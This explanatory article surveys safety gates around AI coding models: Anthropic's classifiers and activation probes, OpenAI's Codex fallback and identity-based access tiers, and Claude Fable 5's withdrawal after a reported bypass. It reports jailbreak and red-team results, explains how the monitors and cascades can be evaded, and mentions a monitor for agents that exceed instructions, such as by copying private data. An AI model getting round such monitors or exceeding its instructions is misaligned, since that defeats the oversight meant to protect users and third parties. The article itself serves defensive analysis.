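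Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs access to the model's internals and about as much computation as the model uses, and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. This goes beyond their proof, which shows that much weaker filters without access to the internals fail in the worst case. The proof does not establish that a filter with access to the internals would need nearly as much computation as the model.

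### The state of the cryptography

The proof relies on unproved assumptions, and AI systems have recently begun to find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) says that people trust the repeated-squaring puzzle partly because they believe factoring large numbers is hard. A filter that could quickly factor the puzzle's modulus, n, could use the setter's shortcut to read the hidden request.

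On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected schemes, so the consequences for this puzzle are unknown. They said the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Most of those standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from a lattice problem, so some time-lock puzzles could remain secure even if factoring became easy.

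It is less certain that the proof would work with other time-lock puzzles. In 2025, Ball and colleagues left open whether any time-lock puzzle would work, because the puzzle has to look random. In the 2026 version, they state that one-way functions make it easy to give a puzzle this property, although their detailed construction still uses repeated squaring.

The choice of replacements is limited, because an ordinary time-lock puzzle can't be built from an idealised hash function (a scrambling function with random-looking outputs) alone. Ananth and Lin (2026), in *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*, avoided this limit with puzzles that are quantum states, but these can't be entered as text prompts to a coding assistant. The result for a shared secret key would hold even without time-lock puzzles, since it needs only one-way functions.

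### Separate classifiers for the request and the answer

Experiments are needed to measure how often real gates fail. Anthropic's experiments concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company has since used classifiers of this kind with a coding model, Claude Fable 5. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the original system, which had separate input and output classifiers.

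A "constitution" listed permitted and forbidden subjects. Language models used it to generate training examples, then translated, reworded and disguised these for variety. The output classifier estimated after each token whether the complete answer would be harmful, so the system could show an answer as the model wrote it and stop partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all or most of a set of forbidden questions. Anthropic set ten questions and offered up to $15,000 for a successful method. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, by Anthropic's estimate, and submitted 113 reports. No reported method produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

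This result provides little evidence about how a usable gate would perform, because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. It also doesn't test a weak filter, since both classifiers started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were protecting.

For a more practical version, Anthropic trained classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons. These classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. With the classifiers, the system blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts that used methods not seen in training, compared with 14% for the model alone.

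Anthropic also measured what each classifier contributed by replaying a sample of the prompts that people had written to attack the prototype. With only the model's own safety training, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%. Adding the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks, which reduced the success rate to 0.5%.

Those prompts were fixed, whereas real attackers adapt. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a pipeline of few-shot-prompted classifiers, which are language models with a few worked examples in their instructions. The pipeline stopped every attack in one test, but 71% of attacks designed to beat the whole pipeline got through.

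### Reading the request and answer together

Further testing showed a weakness in running the two classifiers separately. Some attackers spread a harmful request through innocuous material so that the input classifier missed it. Others got the model to give answers that looked harmless unless they were read alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that such disguises also make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

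Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it. It needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. It used about 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers because a larger model had to process the answers.

The company then built two cheaper systems and paid people to attack all four. The table shows the number of serious breaches, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

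| System | Computing cost, relative to separate classifiers | Serious breaches | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

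The exchange classifier had less than half as many breaches per query as the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, two or fewer of the 15 breaches would have fallen in the smaller test by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems taken together, which had eight breaches in 993,000 queries. If they had been no better than the separate classifiers, chance would have produced a result this good less than 5% of the time. Even this comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic changed some of the questions and the payments between tests, and the systems guarded different models.

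The exchange classifier also took attackers longer to break. Four attacks on the separate classifiers obtained answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* had a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% of Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the older design. The paper reports a larger fall because it uses a less close comparison, the 0.38% rate from the 2025 paper. The two-stage system without a probe refused even less, at 0.036%.

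These rates come from general traffic, where few people ask about dangerous chemistry. Programmers often ask about security for legitimate reasons, so an equally strict gate for malicious code would probably refuse more requests. Even a gate that wrongly refused only 0.05% of calls would interrupt about 10% of harmless 200-call sessions, if its errors were independent.

### A cheap first check

Most of the savings came from using an expensive classifier only when a cheap one had found something suspicious. In the two-stage system, a small exchange classifier reads everything and sends about 10% of exchanges to a larger one. A flag at the first stage costs the user nothing except perhaps a short delay, so the operator can set its threshold low. If the first classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e, the average cost is

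c₁ + e·c₂.

Anthropic's first classifier used about a third as much compute as its second. The whole system used about 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, with 0.33 from the first stage and 0.10 from the second. Because the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute to save much more. A newer second classifier had already reduced compute by a factor of three.

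The drawback is that the second classifier never receives an attack that the first one misses. Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, but new attacks may differ from those. No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

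### Using the generator's internal activations

The final system replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, by the paper's estimate, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

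Anthropic had to adapt the probe's training because users see each answer as the model writes it. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. Anthropic therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so that the probe was not penalised for treating a harmless opening as harmless. Anthropic also averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, which reduced false alarms from a single unusual word.

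The company tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would be a problem for expert users if it were used alone.

The probe and the separate classifier also made different mistakes. Their scores on attacks were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and averaging the probe's and classifier's scores worked better than using either alone. Anthropic chose the best weighting on the same data it used to measure success, so the result is slightly optimistic, but equal weights did almost as well.

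In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to the Haiku classifier. For those, the system uses a weighted average of both scores to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users, and it flagged one request in 2,000. The new system would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model if the separate classifiers added roughly the 23.7% reported in 2025. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, people found one serious breach, after 30 hours' work, and no universal jailbreak.

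### Giving information back to the gate

Anthropic's improvements came largely from giving the gate more information. In the original design, the input classifier had no access to the answer, the output classifier had no access to the request, and neither used the guarded model's activations. The exchange classifier read the request and answer together, and the probe used some of the model's activations.

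This second change matters to the proof because the model must unlock a hidden request before answering it, and its activations may then reveal the request. A probe could read the request from them without having the computing power to unlock it. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns filters with no access to the model's internals. It also does not guarantee that a probe would work, since a model built to deceive might hide the harm in its activations too.

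An exchange classifier is less isolated than *SECURELION*'s output guard, so it loses that guard's protection against manipulative wording. Anthropic's results suggest that the extra context more than made up for this loss, at least for questions about weapons. A probe may also fail when persuasive wording causes the model to represent a harmful request as harmless, which is a good reason to keep a separate classifier at the second stage.

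A probe is also harder to maintain than a separate gate. It is fitted to one model's activations, so a developer who replaces the code generator has to train a new probe. A company that builds a coding assistant on another firm's model usually cannot access the activations, so it has to rely on the supplier's probe or on a classifier that reads only text.

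## OpenAI's Codex: sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, which programmers use from a terminal, a code editor or a web browser. In February 2026, OpenAI added an intent gate that could send suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Users who proved their identity could keep the stronger model. The gate used the account's history and its owner's identity, which a classifier can't get from a conversation.

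OpenAI introduced the gate with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. A High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do either. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks, so the company could not rule out High capability and added the safeguards as a precaution.

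### Categories and layers

OpenAI sorts security-related requests and answers into three main categories. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and vulnerability research by an agent, as long as nobody steals data or deploys malware. Harmful actions include producing working malware, stealing passwords and destroying data on other people's systems.

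A classifier can often tell low-risk work from high-risk work without knowing the user's purpose, because the distinction depends mainly on how advanced and extensive the work is. The category of harmful actions is harder to apply, because the harm may depend on whether the system's owner agreed to the action.

The first safeguard is the code generator's own training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk requests and to refuse harmful actions. For high-risk dual-use requests, the model should help as much as it can without giving the most dangerous details.

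A separate monitor checks prompts, answers and the agent's tool calls, such as the commands it runs. A fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model assigns it to one of the categories. This arrangement has the same advantage and drawback as Anthropic's two-stage classifiers.

OpenAI set the first classifier's threshold to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It tested the reasoning model on difficult examples labelled by experts, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. The reasoning model caught 77.8% of high-risk or harmful prompts and 88.8% of such responses. If the two stages made independent errors, the whole monitor would catch about 70% of these prompts and 80% of these responses. But the monitor has many chances to flag an attacker in a long session, so it may catch a higher share of attackers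 than of individual messages.

The monitor also raised many false alarms. In this test, only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged and 24.1% of the responses it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI accepted this to catch more dangerous activity. The false positive rate depends on what share of the test examples were dangerous, which OpenAI did not publish. If a fifth of the prompts were dangerous, the reasoning model wrongly flagged about a third of the rest. The rate should be far lower on ordinary programming, because the test concentrated on borderline cases.

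People hired to attack the reasoning model searched for universal jailbreaks for 1,375 hours. They found six that worked on all six test requests and 14 that worked on at least four. Testers looked for dangerous content that the model wrongly passed for another 2,151 hours, and experts confirmed 132 cases. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

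OpenAI also adds up the evidence against each account, because an attacker who needs many attempts may have several of them flagged. Automated systems analyse flagged sessions further, and people review some of the most serious. The company can then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

The last layer is access based on trust. At first, anyone logged in could use GPT-5.3-Codex's full capabilities, but those who often used it for high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The programme covers work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and taking malware apart to study it.

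### One request, two users

Suppose an unverified programmer asks Codex to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The first classifier should recognise the subject and pass the request to the reasoning model. If the code is a small web application and the programmer wants a review, the request probably counts as low-risk dual use. GPT-5.3-Codex then answers as usual.

The same sentence could also start a long search through a widely used operating system, in which the agent writes exploits to confirm the flaws it finds. The tool calls and answers then look like high-risk dual use, even though the original request has not changed. The monitor can flag the session, and the system may send the programmer's requests to GPT-5.2, an earlier and less cyber-capable model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the programmer can regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access.

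A verified user who sends the same request should be able to keep using GPT-5.3-Codex, because the programme permits high-risk dual-use work for defence. Monitoring continues, and a user who often seeks help with harmful actions can lose access.

Neither path confirms that the code belongs to the user. OpenAI's rules forbid testing other people's systems without permission, but an identity check only shows who someone is. The check makes it easier to hold a dishonest user to account afterwards, which may deter some people from lying.

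### What fallback gains and what it costs

A refusal takes everything away from an honest user, while a fallback takes away only the difference between two models. It also leaves a malicious user with some help. As before, let p be the share of malicious senders, H the harm from fully answering one of them and B the cost of refusing an honest one. If fallback prevents a fraction h of the harm and costs honest users a fraction b of the benefit, it is better than a full answer when

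phH > (1 − p)bB.

If 1 sender in 100 is malicious, and fallback halves the harm but removes a tenth of the benefit to honest users, fallback is worthwhile once the harm from fully answering a malicious request is about 20 times the benefit of fully answering an honest one. Refusal is worthwhile only once the harm is 99 times the benefit. An operator can therefore justify fallback for less dangerous requests, or with a less accurate monitor, than refusal would require.

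The benefit depends on the fallback model being much less useful to attackers, and the evidence that GPT-5.2 meets this condition is mixed. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 on simulated attacks against whole networks. Of the 11 scenarios with results for both, GPT-5.3-Codex solved ten and GPT-5.2 solved seven. But Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.2 did better on tasks about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with an average success rate of 80% compared with 72%, and in simulated network attacks, by 100% to 86%. Irregular ran the two models in different software, which may explain some of the difference.

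These results suggest that the fallback hindered long operations more than searches for a single flaw. GPT-5.2 may also have added some protection by refusing more requests, since it followed OpenAI's cyber policy slightly better than GPT-5.3-Codex in the company's tests.

OpenAI's first checks applied largely to whole accounts, so a wrongly flagged developer could lose access to the stronger model even for later requests that had nothing to do with security. The company said it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. Each false alarm would then do less harm, but a suspicious user could also go straight back to the stronger model.

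*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collected developers' public reports of such errors. Some developers were working on login systems or network protocols, where the resemblance to an attack is easy to see. Others were changing a user interface or speeding up a machine-learning model for a competition. Affected users got slower responses and weaker code, and GPT-5.2 sometimes refused legitimate security work. These reports show that the errors reached ordinary programming, but not how often. OpenAI said only that it expected the safeguards to affect a very small portion of traffic.

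### Changing the model without telling the user

Users may not notice a fallback as readily as they would a refusal. A user who thinks the stronger model wrote the code may check it less carefully, or waste time wondering why the quality has fallen. A fallback therefore needs a clear notice, which most versions of Codex initially lacked. OpenAI added one to a test version of the command-line tool and promised to add it to the other versions. Until then, users could find out which model had answered only from technical logs.

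In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, a paying user wrote that Codex became slower and seemed different during the afternoon of 12 February. The user had selected GPT-5.3-Codex, but a log showed that GPT-5.2 had answered. The log did not include the reason. The user later reported that the rerouting had returned even after an identity check. A software fault, since repaired, had reportedly caused the system to flag some users wrongly.

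Users also complained on OpenAI's own forum. In the discussion *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user accused the company of using false alarms to take the model away from people who already had it. Another said the new model seemed slow but blamed heavy demand. When requests are rerouted quietly, users who see a delay or a worse answer cannot tell whether the gate caused it.

The forum discussion *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions* records that OpenAI later withdrew both models, including the original fallback, from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers. A fallback model must be weaker than the main model but good enough to be useful, so an operator has to choose a new one as its models improve. Anthropic also adopted a fallback and a verification programme for Claude Fable 5.

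### The argument for access controls

Trusted Access tries to distinguish honest from dishonest people who send identical requests, which better classifiers can't do. Wybitul (2025) argues in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a system that judges only the content of a conversation has to infer the user's circumstances from what the user writes, and an attacker can invent those circumstances. A confirmed identity or job at a research institute is much harder to fake.

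Wybitul proposes using a classifier to sort each answer into a risk category, then checking whether the user holds the credentials for that category. Everyday answers would need no credentials, and clearly harmful ones would remain forbidden to everyone. The operator would publish the requirements so that people could obtain credentials before they needed them. The classifier's task is easier because it does not have to infer the user's intent, but it still has to recognise the category.

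A numerical example shows why this can work. Suppose 10,000 people send the same dual-use request, 100 of them are malicious, and answering a malicious user does 500 times as much harm as refusing an honest one. If the operator can't tell the users apart, it should refuse them all. Now suppose 4,000 users verify themselves and only four of those are malicious. Answering the verified group is worthwhile, because the benefit is 3,996 units and the harm is 2,000. The operator should still refuse the other 6,000, since 96 of them are malicious.

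The result depends on how well verification separates malicious users from legitimate ones. If 40 of the 4,000 verified users were malicious, the same proportion as before, the check would have achieved nothing. An attacker might steal a verified account, pass the check with false documents, or hold a legitimate security job. The remaining risks OpenAI lists include malicious users gaining trusted access and banned users returning under new identities.

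Even in the favourable example, 5,904 honest people get no answer. Some may not know about the programme, and others may object to its terms. In the forum discussion *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user complained about having to provide government identification and a video of their face to use a service that already cost $2,400 a year. After verification, the company or a firm that checks identities for it holds sensitive records linking a named person to an interest in security work.

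Wybitul acknowledges the loss of privacy, unequal access and extra friction, and expects better verification and classifiers to reduce them. Unequal access may be the hardest of these to fix. Wybitul's initial version would require an institution's confirmation for nearly all cybersecurity help beyond basic textbooks, but many capable security researchers work alone, and students often have no employer to vouch for them. OpenAI's February system was more open. It gave everyone access at first and required identification only after repeated high-risk use, so an attacker had some time with the strongest model before the restrictions took effect.

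Delay matters too, especially to defenders. A company that discovers an intrusion needs help the same day and may not have applied for access beforehand. Enterprises that plan ahead can request access for whole teams.

### The safeguards around the GPT-6 models

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level. With suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks dangerous answers. For users outside the trusted access programme, the monitor also blocks large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of exploits that combine several flaws.

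The monitor still has two stages and scans every conversation. Its first stage now includes classifiers that read the generator's internal activations and, like Anthropic's probe, must be fitted to each model. In higher-risk uses, these classifiers run while the model writes. If they detect signs of harm, the system pauses the answer and a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

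OpenAI also trained Astra with an alternative refusal boundary that excludes most dual-use security help, and applies it to accounts it considers higher risk. The monitors examine more context for these accounts. As in AlquistCoder, a judgement made outside the generator changes the generator's behaviour without necessarily stopping the request. But OpenAI can base its judgement on an account's history, so two users may get different answers to the same question.

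Another monitor checks for misconduct by the model rather than the user. It checks Astra's written reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for instance by copying private data without permission. It runs while the agent works and can pause or end a conversation, but harm may occur before it intervenes.

OpenAI reports that Astra without the monitors resisted 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI built the set partly to defeat its earlier models. Four outside organisations tested Astra with its safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's automated searches did find new jailbreaks that obtained help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

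When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, monitor it more closely, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to seek trusted access, or suspend it. The API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products, has different rules from Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an API customer whose traffic exceeds the threshold may temporarily lose access to the model and receive an error. An error is more disruptive than a fallback, but the customer's software can detect it.

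One malicious user could therefore cut off a whole company's service. To avoid this, a customer can give each of its users a separate identifier. OpenAI can then restrict only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. If OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data, it may also block that customer's individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. A customer can appeal the restriction before its seven-day period ends.

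Trusted Access has become a set of tiers under the name Daybreak. In its current guide, OpenAI describes them as follows.

| Access | Intended work | Models with fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Secure code review, patching, planning defences | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Checking reported flaws, studying malware, responding to attacks | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | The models above, newer models including GPT-6.2 Astra, and specialist cyber models |

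Standard access should usually cover requests to find vulnerabilities in one's own code. It usually doesn't cover proving that a flaw is exploitable, which defenders do to decide which repairs are urgent. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of tasks that required a demonstration exploit under standard safeguards and 90% with Daybreak Blue. On authorised attack exercises, its completion rate rose from 8% to 66%. Standard safeguards evidently prevent much legitimate work, and verification restores most of it.

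An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be an adult with an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that helps prevent others from taking over the account. Approval is not automatic even for those who meet these requirements. Daybreak is off by default, so the user has to turn it on before making a request. The user may not use it to serve outside customers.

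Daybreak Red is open only to approved organisations, with a few exceptions. An independent researcher with Blue access can use GPT-6.2 Astra, but only with standard safeguards. The researcher has to switch to an older or less capable model, such as GPT-6 Sol, to get fewer refusals.

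## Claude Fable 5: strict classifiers and a fallback model

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also falls back to a weaker model, but its classifiers are much stricter than OpenAI's original safeguards for Codex. OpenAI restricted users only after repeated high-risk requests, whereas Fable 5's classifiers could divert a user's first request for help with a penetration test. They also diverted many requests that Anthropic thought were probably harmless.

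### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5, which has the same weights, went to the public with classifiers around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models shows why the company was cautious. In a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's protections removed, Mythos 5 turned known crashes into working exploits in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model until then.

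The cyber gate uses the same combination of activation probe and separate classifier that Anthropic developed for questions about weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful cyber exchanges and on attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave most weight to long agent tasks, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers a flagged request and the user sees a notice, which should prevent the confusion that Codex caused by rerouting requests unannounced. In the API, a flagged request fails by default and returns a machine-readable reason, but developers can opt in to automatic fallback. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, and frontier AI development.

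The fallback reduces some abilities much more than others. Judging by the Firefox results, replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 would prevent about 90% of the working exploits. But Mythos 5 reproduced known vulnerabilities from a description 83.8% of the time, and Opus 4.8 did so 78.1% of the time, so the replacement would prevent only about 7% of those successes. Opus 4.8 also has its own cyber safeguards, which may stop some of the remaining attempts.

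### The safety margin

After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories that the classifiers should distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware, removing stolen data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block |
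| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, taking malware apart, responding to an attack | Allow, though some blocks will occur |

The safety margin is the range of requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose even though they are probably harmless. It covers much of the low-risk category and some benign work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request must look very clearly safe to get through, and the company made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

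The margin amounts to a low threshold for flagging. Suppose a gate scores each request from 0 to 1, and openly harmful requests score 0.8. If the threshold is 0.7, a disguise that lowers the score to 0.6 gets the request through. If the threshold is 0.5, the gate still flags the disguised request, but it also flags every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. A wide margin therefore helps against disguises that lower the score slightly, but not against one that makes a harmful request look entirely safe.

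Anthropic similarly argues that many jailbreaks are narrow, and that a jailbreak reaching only the classifiers' safety margin yields output that was unlikely to be dangerous. The company also wanted to release the model's other abilities quickly and improve the classifiers' precision later. It had limited the previous model of this class, Mythos Preview, to Glasswing partners. Most programmers are better off with a model that sends some harmless requests to Opus 4.8 than with no public release.

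However, one of the rules was probably impossible to apply well. It made the risk level of a search for vulnerabilities depend on whether other widely available models could find the same flaws. Nobody can know this before the flaws are found, and a request to review a file looks the same in either case. The boundary also moves each time a competitor releases a better model. A classifier can therefore only estimate which side of the boundary a request falls on, and one with a wide margin will usually block it.

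### How hard the classifiers were to beat

Anthropic's main internal test used an automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual refusal training. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete short offensive tasks, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation when a safeguard blocked it. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. Both Opus models had their own default safeguards.

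Anthropic's tasks covered exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and self-spreading programs, and breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that models as capable as Opus 4.6 could usually complete, so that failures would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. Anthropic describes the tasks in the automated test as mostly simple, and some required little more than encrypting files on a remote server.

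Tests on simple tasks may understate how well the classifiers work, because these tasks contain less evidence of harm than a long attack would. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks. But Anthropic had trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated attackers, so the classifiers may have been unusually effective against this one.

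An attacker could still complete some of the other 95% of tasks, because requests that fall back go to Opus 4.8, and the same automated attacker completed 57% of the tasks with that model. The gate protects only the abilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks, and these tasks did not require them.

On ExploitBench, a harder test that involves writing exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 undisguised attempts. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the stronger model may have done some useful work before then.

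Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the system in competitions run by Gray Swan. The public competition targeted Opus 4.8, which had nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. Participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two attacks each succeeded on one of the simpler tasks. A private competition against Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful. That result adds little evidence, because at the public competition's success rate, 2,000 submissions would produce only 0.04 successes on average. Participants also could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, which makes both results look better than they should.

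Specialists got further. In a few hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long one. Trajectory Labs, a security testing company, spent five days adapting an earlier method and then exploited a Firefox vulnerability using Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests to Fable 5, and none worked.

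These results suggest that the gate stops people who copy a known method and delays experts by hours or days, depending on the task. Anthropic had not promised much more than this. It expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the model

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models in a dispute over these safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access. The company could not check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone.

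Anthropic maintains that the bypass was minor. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Eight models, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By this account, the Amazon researchers had reached the safety margin and obtained only routine defensive work.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the controls on how Anthropic responded to problems with the release. The two accounts are compatible, since a bypass that yields nothing dangerous can still give officials reason to doubt the gate or the company's handling of it.

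Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that some users found the model's performance worse within days of its return. More frequent fallbacks could explain some of these reports, although users of Anthropic's apps should have seen a notice each time.

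The episode also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak's rating depends on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it requires and how easily others could obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing automatically rates 0.

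Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would now rate 0, because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the bypass it describes would rate at or near the bottom of the scale. But Anthropic has an interest in how outsiders rate jailbreaks of its models, and measuring what an attacker gains requires judgement, so the scale will be more credible if someone else applies it.

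### What the strictness cost users

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it is not a false positive rate. It covers the classifiers for biology, chemistry and copying the model as well as the one for cybersecurity.

An average over all users also doesn't show how much the flag rate varies by type of work. If 3% of sessions involve security work, and the gate flags all of these and 1% of the rest, the overall rate is just under 4%. That is within Anthropic's figure, yet people doing security work are interrupted in every session. A rate for each type of work would be much more informative.

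Scores on coding tests give another indication of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the versions that followed in September, share the same weights, so differences between them should come mainly from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a score of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Some of the gap may be chance. But if the safeguards caused all of it, they prevented Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it could otherwise have completed, even after Anthropic had made them more precise.

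SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that security researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti of IBM and Matt Suiche, complained soon after the launch that the safeguards blocked harmless requests. By September, such interventions had become one of developers' main criticisms of the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had deliberately started out conservative. It had said much the same at launch, when it acknowledged that false alarms would frustrate some users and promised to reduce them.

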